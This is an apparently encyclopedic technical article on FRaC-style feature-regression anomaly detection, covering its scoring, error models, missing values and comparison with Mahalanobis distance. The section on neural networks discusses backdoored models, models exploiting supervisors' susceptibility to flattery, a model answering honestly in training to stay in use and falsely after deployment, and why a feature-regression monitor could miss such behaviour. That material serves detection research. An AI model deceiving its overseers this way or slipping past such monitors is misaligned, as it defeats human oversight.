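# Feature-regression anomaly detection for out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs in neural networks

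## What feature-regression detectors are meant to catch

Feature-regression anomaly detection is a family of machine-learning methods for finding samples whose measurements break their usual relationships to one another. The detector trains on data that is wholly or mostly normal, learning to predict each measured value of a sample (each *feature*) from the sample's other values. It then makes the same predictions for a new sample and flags the sample if they are far off. *Anomaly Detection Using an Ensemble of Feature Models* (Noto, Brodley and Slonim, 2010) introduced the best-known example, FRaC (Feature Regression and Classification). Early work applied the approach to network logs and gene-expression data. Its use for flagging unusual or adversarial inputs to neural networks is newer, and it is much less clear whether it works there.

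Feature-regression detectors are meant to catch inputs whose values are each common but rarely occur together. Robust Intelligence (2021), a company that sells AI-security software, describes a fraudster who fakes a new location for an online payment but forgets to change the time zone to match. The payment might appear to come from Paris while the device keeps Chicago time. Few honest customers produce that combination, but each value is common on its own, so checking either one alone finds nothing.

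Suppose two features each follow a bell curve in the normal data, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. In a sample with the values 1.5 and −1.5, neither value is unusual on its own, since about 13% of normal samples lie at least that far from the mean on any one feature. But the first value predicts 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for the second, so the residual (the observed value minus the predicted one) is −2.85. Prediction errors in normal data have a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44, so this residual is about six and a half standard deviations below zero.

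Many older detectors instead compare where a new point lies with where the normal training points lie. Noto and colleagues designed FRaC for data in which that comparison fails because the normal samples occupy no recognisable region, even though some of their features are consistently related. With two features, the choice of approach hardly matters, because the odd point visibly lies off the diagonal band. If we add a hundred features of pure noise on the same scale, the squared distance between two normal samples averages a little over 200 and varies by about 28 either way, which masks the few units that the clash between the two original features contributes. The prediction error on the clashing feature stays as large as before, provided the predictor has learned to ignore the noise.

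### Anomalous, out of distribution, adversarial

*Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), defines *anomalies* as patterns in data that do not fit a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. Fraud, intrusion, terrorist activity and system breakdowns can all produce them. Whether a pattern is an anomaly depends on what is normal for the data being examined, so a payment that is routine among one bank's customers may be an anomaly among another's.

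An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source than the reference data. For example, if a model learned from one hospital's scanners, chest images from another hospital's new scanner are out of distribution, even if the patient is healthy and the model reads the image correctly. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has chosen to make a model err or misbehave. It does not have to look unusual. If the fraudster had remembered to reset the clock, the input would still have been adversarial, but its values for those two features would have been ordinary.

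People who run networks also have to deal with unusual traffic that isn't malicious. In a mobile ad hoc network, wireless devices relay each other's traffic without fixed routers, and each device keeps its own record of the available routes. Zhang, Lee and Huang (2003), in *Intrusion Detection Techniques for Mobile Wireless Networks*, observe that a device sending out false routing information may be under an attacker's control, or may just be out of sync because it moved.

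A detector trained only on normal data can respond only to how unusual an input is, which is a deliberate tradeoff. Security work also uses misuse detection, which matches activity against patterns of known attacks. A typical rule would raise an alarm after more than four failed logins within two minutes. According to Zhang and colleagues, misuse detection is accurate and efficient on known attacks but misses truly new ones, while anomaly detection needs no prior knowledge of an attack but may be unable to describe what it has found and may raise many false alarms.

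### Two kinds of training data

An ordinary classifier can detect anomalies if every training sample is labeled as normal or anomalous. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* describes this supervised setup as having little practical relevance, because in many applications nobody knows the anomalies in advance.

A *semi-supervised* detector trains only on normal samples and must then identify anomalies that arrive later. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the term usually means learning from a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones.) This approach is useful when each anomaly occurs only once, because such anomalies cannot form a training class. In medicine, for example, Tufts University's *Characterizing Systematic Anomalies in eXpression Data (CSAX)* notes that samples from healthy patients may be fairly easy to collect, while the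 abnormalities of interest may be rare and one of a kind.

In *unsupervised* detection, the task is to find anomalies in unlabelled data that are mostly normal. Noto, Brodley and Slonim (2011) argue in *FRaC* that many real fraud and intrusion problems are unsupervised, because checking every training record is impractical or impossible. The drawback is that a predictor trained on enough fraudulent payments will predict them well, and they will stop looking odd.

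Feature regression needs no anomaly labels in either setting, because each sample already contains the values to be predicted. *Novelty Discovery with Heterogeneous Features*, a project on database security, relied on this property. Its training logs contained no attacks, which ruled out ordinary supervised learning. The logs also mixed numbers, categories and sets of values, which standard unsupervised methods handled poorly. The project instead predicted each feature in turn, which turned one unlabeled problem into many ordinary supervised ones.

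### How tests measure a detector

Most detectors output a score, with higher meaning more anomalous, but don't set a threshold for calling an input an anomaly. Researchers usually start by measuring how well the scores rank anomalies above normal samples, using the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or simply AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample. Suppose two anomalies score 9 and 4, and three normal samples score 5, 2 and 1. The anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible anomaly-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

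A detector's AUROC depends heavily on how hard the anomalies are. *Circuit Design in Biology and Machine Learning. II. Anomaly Detection* reports that in a standard benchmark of computer network attacks, 22 of 36 features separate attacks from normal traffic better than chance when used alone, and the best 15 reach AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.82. Adding up yes-or-no votes from the 22 features gives 0.93. Choosing those 22 required knowing which records were attacks, information that a detector of new attacks lacks. Still, when single features separate attacks this well, a high AUROC is weak evidence that a method can detect inconsistencies between features.

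The *false positive rate* is the share of normal samples that raise an alarm at a given threshold. Normal samples vastly outnumber anomalies in most deployments, so even a low false positive rate can mean that most alarms are false, which the AUROC does not show. With a million normal inputs a day and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector produces 10,000 false alarms. If there are also 100 attacks that day and the detector catches them all, about one alarm in a hundred is real.

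### From network routing to FRaC

Predicting every feature from the rest has a clear precedent in network security. In *Cross-Feature Analysis for Detecting Ad-Hoc Routing Anomalies*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2003) proposed learning the correlations among features of normal traffic and using them as a profile of normality to catch attacks nobody had described yet.

Huang and Lee summarise the method in *A Cooperative Intrusion Detection System for Ad Hoc Networks*. They defined 141 features covering network layout, routing operations, traffic and device speed, without any particular attack in mind. For each feature, they trained a decision tree (a classifier that sorts samples by a sequence of simple tests) to predict it from the other 140. For a new record, each tree gives the probability of its feature's actual value. The detector averages the 141 probabilities and raises an alarm if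 the average falls below a threshold. Huang and Lee set the threshold on separate validation data to keep false alarms to about 1%.

In simulation, the detector caught 98% of abnormal events when a device dropped packets it should have forwarded, and 99% when an attacker flooded the network. It did less well on two subtler attacks, catching 85% when false route messages drew all traffic to a victim and 87% when forged messages sent traffic round in a loop. False alarm rates stayed between 0.89% and 0.98%. These are good results for a method that used no information about the attacks, but the false alarms would still be frequent in operation. The system took a reading every five seconds, so a rate just under 1% means six or seven false alarms in every hour without an attack. Huang and Lee simulated the traffic because no real attack traces were publicly available.

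FRaC (feature regression and classification) keeps one predictor per feature, using regression for numerical features and classification for categories. It replaces the average probability with a measure of how surprising each value is. The same group at Tufts then applied FRaC to individual patients with CSAX, which computes a FRaC score for every gene in a sample and looks for groups of related genes whose activity is consistently unexpected. Tufts University presents CSAX as a way to explain anomalies as well as find them, since the gene groups point to the biological process in which the normal relationships no longer hold.

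### Anomalies inside a neural network

A neural network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights fixed during training and passes a new list to the next layer. The lists between input and output are the network's *hidden activations*. In a large language model, every fragment of text has a list of thousands of numbers at every layer. If an engineer records one such list per input as a row in a table, each coordinate becomes a column, and the table has the same form as a table of routing statistics or gene levels. A feature-regression detector can therefore run on this table, at least in principle.

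The motivation for this comes from a separate research programme, which Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, set out in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model represents internally but may not output. His running example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour, and in a set of trusted cases the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the predicted picture is the same, but the usual explanation, that light is reflecting off a stable object nobody has touched, no longer accounts for it.

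*Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Christiano describes the task with a function *f* that reduces the model's output to one number, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted cases, *f* varies around its average E[*f*], and certain mechanisms in the model account for that variation. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] the same mechanisms explain. This differs from ordinary out-of-distribution detection because a model can process an innocuous input abnormally or a bizarre input normally. Images from the new hospital scanner may be unusual inputs that the model processes normally.

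In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes a testable set-up in which a detector must sort a network's untrusted inputs into normal and anomalous. The detector is given trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour is assumed to be normal. It may also learn from untrusted inputs, but is not told which are anomalous. Jenner acknowledges that there is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism", so researchers have to use example problems instead. A popular example is a backdoored model, which someone has trained to behave well except when a secret trigger appears in the input. ARC values backdoors because the behaviour demonstrably comes from two different mechanisms, which makes it easy to tell whether a detector works.

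Text alone may not reveal such differences. A comment under Jenner's post describes an attacker who searches for a string that makes a language model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. If the string follows a sum whose answer really is 170, the reply is the same as if the model had calculated it. The prompt would reveal the attack, since such strings tend to look like gibberish, but the output would not. Flattery is a more everyday example. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), an experimental paper, suggests that models may learn to exploit the effect of flattery on their supervisors without the supervisors noticing. Asking the same people to read the transcripts more carefully may not help much, because they fail to notice the cue that drives the behaviour. A signal from the activations could be used to filter out such episodes or prompt a closer look. It could not replace the text,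 because a person can read text and judge it for harm but cannot do so directly with several thousand raw activations.

Feature regression may be poorly suited to this purpose for conceptual reasons. ARC hopes to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its weights and then test whether the explanation still holds on a new input. A feature-regression detector learns only which activations normally predict which others, and its user treats a broken relationship as a sign that the mechanism has changed. An unfamiliar topic could break these relationships while the model works as usual. The detector could also miss a new mechanism that leaves them largely intact. ARC's own worst case tends toward this second problem, because a model that gives accurate answers during training to stay in use, then gives false ones after deployment, would rely on the same parts of the network for both.

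## Training the predictors and computing the score

To judge how surprising a value is, FRaC needs to know how far each predictor's errors usually range. Starting from a table of normal samples, with one row per sample and one column per feature, the steps are:

1. For each feature, take its column as the target and the other columns as inputs.
2. Split the samples into *k* groups, or folds. Train a predictor on all the groups but one, predict the target in the group left out, and repeat until every sample has a prediction.
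3. Fit an *error model* to these held-out predictions. The error model estimates how probable each possible prediction error is.
4. Retrain the predictor on all the samples.
5. For a new sample, predict each feature, use the error model to find how surprising the observed value is, and add up the results.

### Choosing targets, inputs and learners

By default, Noto and colleagues predict each column from all the others. This suits a detector of unknown anomalies because it requires no knowledge of which relationships matter, but it works badly when two columns record the same thing. If a payments table lists each amount in both euros and dollars at a fixed rate, each of these columns predicts the other almost perfectly, and neither predictor will use the other payment data. The held-out errors will be little more than rounding, so a harmless change in the rounding rule could look like a severe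 anomaly. Dropping one of the two columns avoids both problems.

Someone who knows the data can choose the targets by hand. *aTEMPO* (Pietras, Power and Slonim) predicts only a patient's age, but does so thousands of times, each time from a different set of related genes. Gene activity changes with age in healthy people, so a large error may mean that disease has disturbed a process that normally changes with age. aTEMPO is related to FRaC and comes from the same group at Tufts, but it is a separate method. The paper also cites earlier work by the group in which modelling a small subset of the features detected anomalies about as accurately as modelling all of them.

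Any learning algorithm that outputs a prediction can be used. Noto and colleagues relied mainly on linear support vector machines and decision trees. A linear support vector machine for regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the inputs. Training ignores errors below a set tolerance, penalises larger ones in proportion to their size, and penalises large weights. The penalty on weights matters for gene-expression data, which typically has tens of thousands of features and far fewer samples. In the smallest data set that Pietras and colleagues used to compare aTEMPO with FRaC and other detectors, the training set held eight healthy smokers. With so few samples, many combinations of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the penalty favours those with small weights, which are less likely to reflect chance patterns. Linear models are also quick to train, which helps because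 the method needs *k* + 1 training runs for every feature.

Decision trees suit tables that contain categories, because a tree can split on a category without turning it into numbers. They can also represent relationships that hold only under certain conditions. For example, a customer's home address might predict the device's time zone only when the customer isn't travelling. But a regression tree outputs a limited set of values, so it approximates a smooth trend in steps and leaves larger residuals than a linear model would.

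A detector can only detect violations of relationships that its predictors were able to learn. Suppose one feature is always the square of another, whose values are distributed symmetrically around zero. The two are uncorrelated, so a linear predictor cannot learn the relationship, and the error model treats the squared feature as unpredictable. A sample that violates the rule would then score much like any other. FRaC allows several learners per feature, each adding its own term to the score, so a user can use both a tree and a linear model, though this takes more computation.

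### Measuring errors on held-out samples

Step 2 is needed because a predictor's errors are smaller on its own training samples than on new ones. For example, an ordinary linear regression with 50 inputs and 100 training samples will fit some of the noise even if none of the inputs is related to the target. Its average squared error will be about half the target's true variance on the training samples and about twice the variance on new ones. An error model fitted to the training errors would therefore underestimate squared errors on new samples by a factor of about four, and normal new samples would look anomalous.

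Cross-validation avoids this only if the held-out samples are independent of the training samples. If the same patient appears twice in the table, or the log contains readings taken seconds apart, near-copies can end up on both sides of the split, and the errors will again come out too small. Keeping related samples in the same fold prevents this.

The number of folds also affects the result. Each predictor in step 2 learns from only part of the data, so it tends to be slightly worse than the final predictor from step 4, and the error model tends to allow for slightly larger errors than it should. More folds shrink this gap but require more training. aTEMPO uses the maximum number of folds, leaving out one healthy sample at a time, which is practical with a few dozen healthy samples.

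No choice of folds can make up for a shortage of samples. A standard deviation estimated from eight errors is typically off by about a quarter. If the estimate is a quarter too low, each squared error counts for nearly 80% more than it should.

### Fitting the error models

For a numerical feature, the simplest error model is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with the mean and standard deviation of the held-out residuals. Only two numbers have to be estimated, so it works with small data sets. The alternative is a density estimate, which fits a smooth curve of any shape to the residuals.

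The shape of the error distribution matters when the errors fall into clumps. Suppose a machine has an unrecorded switch, and the predictor for its temperature is always about one degree too high or too low, depending on the switch. A Gaussian fitted to those errors peaks at zero, so it treats zero as the least surprising error even though it never occurred in normal operation. A density estimate that follows the two clumps would treat an error of zero as very unusual. Hyndman and Frazier (2026), in *Anomaly detection using surprisals*, call such cases "inlier" anomalies and criticise detection methods that look only at the tails of a distribution. Their framework is more general than FRaC. It defines an anomaly as an observation with unusually low probability under a model, and allows for the model being wrong.

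A density estimate isn't necessarily safer than a single Gaussian in the tails. If it is built from narrow bell curves, it falls even faster beyond the largest held-out residual, so a new sample with one error slightly larger than any seen before can receive an enormous score.

For a categorical feature, the error model is a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each actual category occurred with each predicted one. Suppose the classifier predicted Paris time for 1,000 held-out payments, and the device was on Paris time in 980 of them, London time in 18 and Chicago time in 2. When the classifier predicts Paris time for a new payment, the estimated probabilities of the three time zones are 0.98, 0.018 and 0.002. A combination that never occurred would get a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so the user should add a small count to every cell.

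The error model lets FRaC give reliable predictors more weight than unreliable ones. Huang and colleagues' earlier method had a simpler variant, the average match count, which is the share of features whose predicted category is correct and so treats all mistakes alike. A miss by a predictor that is right 99% of the time is much stronger evidence of an anomaly than a miss by one that is right half the time, but both reduce the match count by the same amount. Averaging probabilities, the other score from that work, does distinguish the two, but it hardly separates a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.000001, whereas their logarithms differ widely.

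### The normalized surprisal

The *surprisal* of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In the payment example, Paris time has a surprisal of −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02 nats, London time 4.0 and Chicago time 6.2. For a measured number, the same calculation uses a probability density instead of a probability.

FRaC's score for a sample *x* is its *normalized surprisal*:

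NS(*x*) = Σᵢ [ −ln *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ | *x̂*ᵢ) − *H*ᵢ ]

The sum runs over the features whose values are present in the sample. *x*ᵢ is the observed value of feature *i*, *x̂*ᵢ is its value as predicted from the other features, and *p*ᵢ is the probability or density that the error model assigns to *x*ᵢ given that prediction. *H*ᵢ is the feature's *entropy*, its average surprisal in the training data when nothing else about the sample is known. A categorical feature that nearly always takes the same value has an entropy close to zero, and one with eight equally common values has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats.

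A term is negative when the observed value, given the prediction, is less surprising than the feature's values usually are without a prediction, and positive when it is more surprising. Inputs with higher totals are more anomalous.

If the feature and its prediction errors both follow bell curves, the term has a simple form. Let *v* be the variance of the feature, *s*² the variance of its held-out errors, and *r* the residual, with errors averaging zero. The term for that feature is then:

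½ ln(*s*²/*v*) + ½ (*r*²/*s*² − 1)

The first part is the same for every sample and depends only on how predictable the feature is. It is zero if the other features do not help predict this one, and becomes more negative as prediction improves. The second part compares the squared residual with its usual size and averages zero over normal samples.

Subtracting the entropy also makes the terms independent of the units of measurement. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres divides every density by 1,000, which raises both the surprisal and the entropy by 6.9 nats and leaves their difference unchanged. aTEMPO instead fits a Gaussian to the held-out errors and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of an error at least as large as the one observed. Because aTEMPO uses a probability rather than a density, its terms are also independent of units, and they are never negative.

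The sum of the terms is best used to rank samples. It is not the surprisal of the sample as a whole, so it does not measure how rarely such a sample would occur. The probability of two values occurring together is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. FRaC uses the probability of each value given the other, so it counts a single mismatch between two features twice. With many interrelated features, one wrong value can also distort the predictions for all the features that depend on it.

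### A worked example with two features

In the earlier example, the two normally distributed features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each predictor multiplies the other feature by 0.9, and its errors have variance 0.19. Each feature has an entropy of ½ ln(2π*e*) ≈ 1.42 nats.

In the sample (2, 2), both predictions are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so both residuals are 0.2. The surprisal of each feature is:

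½ ln(2π × 0.19) + 0.2²/(2 × 0.19) ≈ 0.09 + 0.11 ≈ 0.19 nats

Subtracting the entropy gives about −1.23 per feature, and the score is about −2.45.

In the sample (1, −1), the predictor estimates the first value as −0.9 from the second, leaving a residual of 1.9. The other residual is −1.9. The squared-residual term of the surprisal is now 1.9²/(2 × 0.19) = 9.5 nats, so each feature contributes about 8.17 nats after the entropy is subtracted, and the score is about 16.3.

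| Sample | Typical size of each residual | Surprisal per feature | Normalized surprisal | Sum of squared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.2 | 0.19 | −2.45 | 8 |
| (1, −1) | 1.9 | 9.59 | 16.34 | 2 |
| Average over normal samples | 0.44 | 0.59 | −1.66 | 2 |

The last column is the squared distance from the mean, a simple measure of how extreme the values are, and it ranks the samples in the opposite order. The squared distance of (2, 2) is four times the average for normal samples, while that of (1, −1) is exactly average. Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account, would also pick out (1, −1).

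The sample (2, 2) scores below the normal average because its two values agree unusually well, even though both are large. FRaC has no separate term for the size of the values.

### Why unpredictable features still add noise

Noto and colleagues designed the score to discount unreliable predictors and noisy features, and much of this discounting comes from the error model. If the other features did not help predict a feature with variance 1, its prediction errors would also have variance 1. A residual of 1.9 would then contribute 1.9²/2 ≈ 1.8 nats to the surprisal, compared with 9.5 nats in the example above.

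Subtracting the entropy only partly discounts unpredictable features, because it removes their average contribution but not the variation between samples. For an unpredictable feature, *s*² equals *v*, and the term reduces to ½ (*r*²/*s*² − 1). Over normal samples, this has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats. If many such features are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows with the square root of their number, reaching about 7 nats for 100 features and about 71 for 10,000.

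The clash in (1, −1) raises the score 18 nats above the average for normal inputs. That would usually still stand out among 100 noise features but would be lost among 10,000, even if every predictor had correctly learned to ignore the noise. A single extreme value can raise the score by a similar amount, since a residual six standard deviations from its mean adds 6²/2 = 18 nats. Tables with thousands of columns are likely to contain a few features that produce errors this large more often than a normal distribution predicts, and those features can dominate the ranking.

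One remedy is to sum fewer terms. Pietras and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to gene sets that are known to matter in the disease, or to those whose models predict significantly well. They tested the first option on telling healthy people from carriers of the Huntington's disease gene who had no symptoms yet. Summing over all the gene sets, aTEMPO had an average AUROC of 0.520, barely better than chance. Keeping only the gene sets that differed between healthy people and patients with symptoms raised it to 0.727. The same selection raised the average AUROC of CSAX, which builds on FRaC's scores for individual genes, from 0.469 to 0.610. But the selection relied on labelled patients with the same disease, so these gains are weak evidence that it would help detect anomalies of an unknown kind.

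Selecting features by predictability needs no labelled anomalies. A user can use the held-out errors to find predictors that do no better than guessing the mean, and leave their terms out of the score. However, an extreme value in a feature whose term was left out will no longer raise the score through that term.

### Missing values

If a sample has no recorded value for a feature, FRaC sets that feature's term to zero. Subtracting the entropy affects the ranking only when values are missing. For complete samples, the entropies add up to the same constant, so the subtraction shifts every score equally. In the two-feature example, the constant is about 2.84 nats. Without the subtraction, (2, 2) and (1, −1) would score 0.39 and 19.18, still 18.8 apart. Fewer entropies are subtracted for a sample with missing values, so its score shifts by a different amount.

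Subtracting the entropies can change the ranking. Suppose the example has a third feature, a category that is unrelated to the other two and has eight equally common values, so its surprisal is always 2.08 nats. One sample has the values (2, 2) and a recorded category, and another has the values (1, 0.4) and no recorded category. Their total surprisals are 2.47 and 1.91, so the first sample looks more anomalous, but only because its total includes the category's surprisal. Subtracting the entropies gives scores of −2.45 and −0.92. The second sample now ranks as more anomalous, as it should, because its two measured values fit each other less well.

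The correction is exact only for unpredictable features, whose terms average zero. A predictable feature has a negative average term, −0.83 nats in the example, so setting the term to zero when the value is missing makes the sample look more anomalous. A normal sample with dozens of missing values in predictable features could score well above a complete one for that reason alone. Subtracting each feature's average held-out surprisal instead of its entropy would remove the bias, but the result would no longer be the published score.

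A missing value also leaves a gap in the inputs of every other predictor. Setting the missing feature's own term to zero doesn't fix this, and the common approach of filling the gap with the feature's mean can inflate the other terms. Suppose the first feature is 2 and the second is missing. If the gap is filled with the mean, 0, the predictor outputs 0 for the first feature, and the residual is 2. The error model was fitted to complete samples, where residuals are typically about 0.44, so the term is 9.2 nats. A predictor trained without the second feature would also output 0, but its typical error would be about 1, so the term would be only 1.5 nats.

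*Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018) compares five ways of handling missing values in standard anomaly detectors, not in FRaC. Its analysis and, for the most part, its experiments support two of them over filling in the mean. One fills in the most probable value given the values that are present. The other, proportional distribution, applies only to tree-based methods. When a split depends on a missing value, the sample goes down both branches, each weighted by the share of training samples that took it. FRaC's decision trees could use proportional distribution directly.

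Filling in the most probable value needs more care in FRaC, because that value may come from the same feature it is then used to predict. In the two-feature case, the most probable value for the missing feature is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Predicting the first feature from 1.8 gives 1.62, so the residual is only 0.38 and the term drops to −0.95 nats. Because of the circularity, this close match is not evidence that the sample is normal. In a larger table, the user can avoid the problem by estimating the missing input separately for each target, without using that target.

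## Which anomalies the score catches and which it misses

When every predictor is linear and every error model is Gaussian, FRaC's ranking follows a formula that is easy to compare with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance is a sample's distance from the mean of the normal data, with each direction measured relative to how much the normal data vary in it. Both scores use the same correlations but weight them differently, and the weighting determines which anomalies each one catches.

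### The linear Gaussian case

Let *x* be a sample of *p* features, each measured from its mean. Let *P* be the inverse of the normal data's covariance matrix, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix containing only the diagonal entries of *P*. Erickson and Rydén (2025), in *Non-asymptotic Estimation of Sparse Partial Correlation via Joint Partial Regression*, set out how *P* relates to regression. Suppose the best linear predictor of feature *i* gives feature *j* the coefficient θᵢⱼ, and its errors have variance τᵢ². Then:

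*P*ᵢᵢ = 1/τᵢ² and *P*ᵢⱼ = −θᵢⱼ/τᵢ²

The residual is the feature's value minus the weighted sum of the others, so:

*r*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − Σⱼ θᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ = (*Px*)ᵢ / *P*ᵢᵢ

Dividing each squared residual by its variance gives (*Px*)ᵢ²/*P*ᵢᵢ. Summing over the features gives the feature-regression sum *S*, shown here with the squared Mahalanobis distance *M*²:

*S* = *x*′*PD*⁻¹*Px*

*M*² = *x*′*Px*

Both average *p* over normal samples. For complete samples, FRaC's normalized surprisal is *S*/2 plus a constant, so it gives the same ranking as *S*.

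The extra factor *D*⁻¹*P* changes how much each direction counts. Measure every feature in units of its typical prediction error, then rotate the axes so that the normal data are uncorrelated along them. If the data have variance *v*ₖ along axis *k* and the sample lies at *c*ₖ on it, the two scores are:

*M*² = Σₖ *c*ₖ²/*v*ₖ

*S* = Σₖ *c*ₖ²/*v*ₖ²

Feature regression therefore multiplies each Mahalanobis term by 1/*v*ₖ, which gives more weight to directions in which normal data vary less.

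### Extreme samples that keep the usual relations

In the two-feature example with correlation 0.9, normal data vary most along the diagonal, where the two values rise and fall together. Compared with *M*², feature regression gives deviations along the diagonal a tenth of the weight and deviations across it 1.9 times the weight.

The sample (1, −1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20 and a feature-regression sum of 38, while normal samples average 2 on both. The sample (4, 4) has a squared distance of 16.8, which only about one normal sample in 4,500 reaches. But its feature-regression sum is only 1.68, slightly below the normal average, because the regressions predict 3.6 for each feature, leaving residuals of just 0.4.

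Feature regression can miss extreme samples whose features keep their usual relations. A payment fifty times a customer's normal amount could go unflagged if the tax, the fee and the loyalty points all rose in proportion. When each score's threshold is set to flag 1% of normal samples, Mahalanobis distance flags samples of the form (*t*, *t*) once *t* reaches about 3, while feature regression flags them only once *t* reaches about 11.

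The blind spot can get worse as more features share a common influence. Suppose a table has 100 features, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and a sample has every feature five standard deviations above its mean. That shift alone adds about 50 to the squared Mahalanobis distance but only about 0.5 to the feature-regression sum.

*ADBench* (2022), a benchmark of anomaly detectors, includes recipes for several kinds of synthetic anomaly. In *dependency anomalies*, each feature keeps its usual distribution but is independent of the others. *Local anomalies* have the normal covariance multiplied by five, and *clustered anomalies* form a group with a shifted mean. For versions of these anomalies in the two-feature example, the table shows the share each score would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate, assuming Gaussian data and a known covariance.

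| Anomalies | Mahalanobis distance | Feature regression |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency: independent features with their usual spread | 35% | 41% |
| Local: covariance multiplied by five | 40% | 26% |
| Clustered: the normal spread, but centred on (4, 4) | 89% | 2% |

Feature regression is only slightly better than *M*² at catching broken relationships, the anomalies it is designed for, and it misses almost the whole cluster. Its advantage grows when the table also has many unrelated features, because these add the same noise to both scores. With 100 such features, the broken relationship in (1, −1) raises *M*² by about 1.3 standard deviations of its normal variation and *S*, the feature-regression score, by about 2.5.

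Counting large residuals instead of adding up all residuals does not remove the blind spot. *XION* (2026), a detector for network traffic, divides each residual by its usual size on benign data and raises an alarm if at least two of these ratios exceed a threshold. This stops one large residual from dominating the result. But the sample (4, 4) would still pass at any reasonable threshold, because both of its standardized residuals are about 0.9. The sample (1, −1) has two standardized residuals of about 4.4, so one broken relationship between two features can trigger the alarm.

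### Why the choice of coordinates matters

Changing a feature's units affects neither the feature-regression sum nor Mahalanobis distance. Mixing the features through an invertible linear transformation also leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged, but it can greatly change the feature-regression sum.

*Principal components* are the clearest example. These new coordinates are weighted sums of the original features, chosen to be uncorrelated in the normal data. Their covariance matrix is diagonal, so *P* equals *D* and *S* becomes *x*′*Px*, the squared Mahalanobis distance. Knowing one component doesn't help a linear predictor estimate another, so each prediction is the mean and each residual is the component's own value.

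In the two-feature example, the principal components are (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2, with variance 1.9, and (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2, with variance 0.1. In these coordinates, (4, 4) becomes (5.66, 0), and its feature-regression sum rises from 1.68 to 16.8. The sum for (1, −1) falls from 38 to 20. With the same data and learning algorithm, the change of coordinates makes the extreme sample easy to catch and the clash less noticeable.

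A routine preprocessing step can therefore remove the relationships that a linear feature-regression detector learns. In *When lookout sees crackle*, Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026) rotate and scale their data until the features are uncorrelated and have approximately unit variance. They do this to make density estimates more efficient for their detector, lookout. But linear feature regression on the transformed data would do little more than measure distance from the centre.

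The choice of coordinates matters less when the columns are meaningful in themselves, such as a payment's location and its time zone, because the user has a reason to care about how they relate. It matters more for a network's hidden activations, where the detector's designer has to choose the coordinates. Principal components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, so a nonlinear predictor could still find relationships between them.

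### Pseudo-likelihood and joint probability

Adding up conditional surprisals has a precedent in statistics. For variables on a grid or network, finding the probability of a whole configuration often takes too much computation. *Calibration of conditional composite likelihood for Bayesian inference on Gibbs random fields* (2015) explains that Julian Besag's 1975 *pseudo-likelihood* method replaces the joint likelihood with a product of conditional probabilities, one for each variable given all the others. In *Conditional probability approach to spatial interaction*, Besag (1975) argues briefly for conditional models on the grounds that they are intuitively appealing and can handle non-Gaussian data.

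The negative logarithm of that product is a sum of conditional surprisals, which FRaC computes before subtracting the entropies. *A convex pseudo-likelihood framework for high dimensional partial correlation estimation* (Khare, Oh and Rajaratnam, 2013) gives Gaussian versions that weight each squared regression residual by *P*ᵢᵢ. For a single sample, this is *S*/2 plus a constant.

Statisticians use pseudo-likelihood to estimate a model's parameters from many samples, which it can do well without giving the correct probability of any one sample. FRaC instead uses it to rank individual samples, so its difference from the joint probability can affect the ranking.

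With two features, the difference is easy to write down. Let *J* be the surprisal of the two values together, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the surprisals of each value on its own. A conditional probability is the joint probability divided by the probability of the value it is conditioned on, so:

−ln *p*(*x*₁ | *x*₂) − ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = 2*J* − *m*₁ − *m*₂

The score therefore subtracts the surprisal of each value on its own, which is why it misses (4, 4). For that point, 2*J* is 18.9 nats, but the two individual surprisals add up to 17.8, leaving only 1.0. For (1, −1), 2*J* is 22.0 nats and the individual surprisals add up to only 2.8, leaving 19.2.

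Separately trained predictors may not correspond to any joint distribution. For example, the predictor for one feature might rely heavily on a second feature, while the second feature's predictor ignores the first. Erickson and Rydén note that fitting a separate penalized regression for each feature does not produce a symmetric estimate of *P*, and an inverse covariance matrix must be symmetric. Their method fits all the regressions together under constraints that ensure a valid matrix. A FRaC detector can compute its score without a valid matrix, but the formula for *S* is then only an approximation.

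Separate regressions have a practical advantage when samples are scarce. If there are more features than samples, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so Mahalanobis distance needs some form of regularization. Penalized predictors can still be trained one at a time.

### Adding back the extreme values

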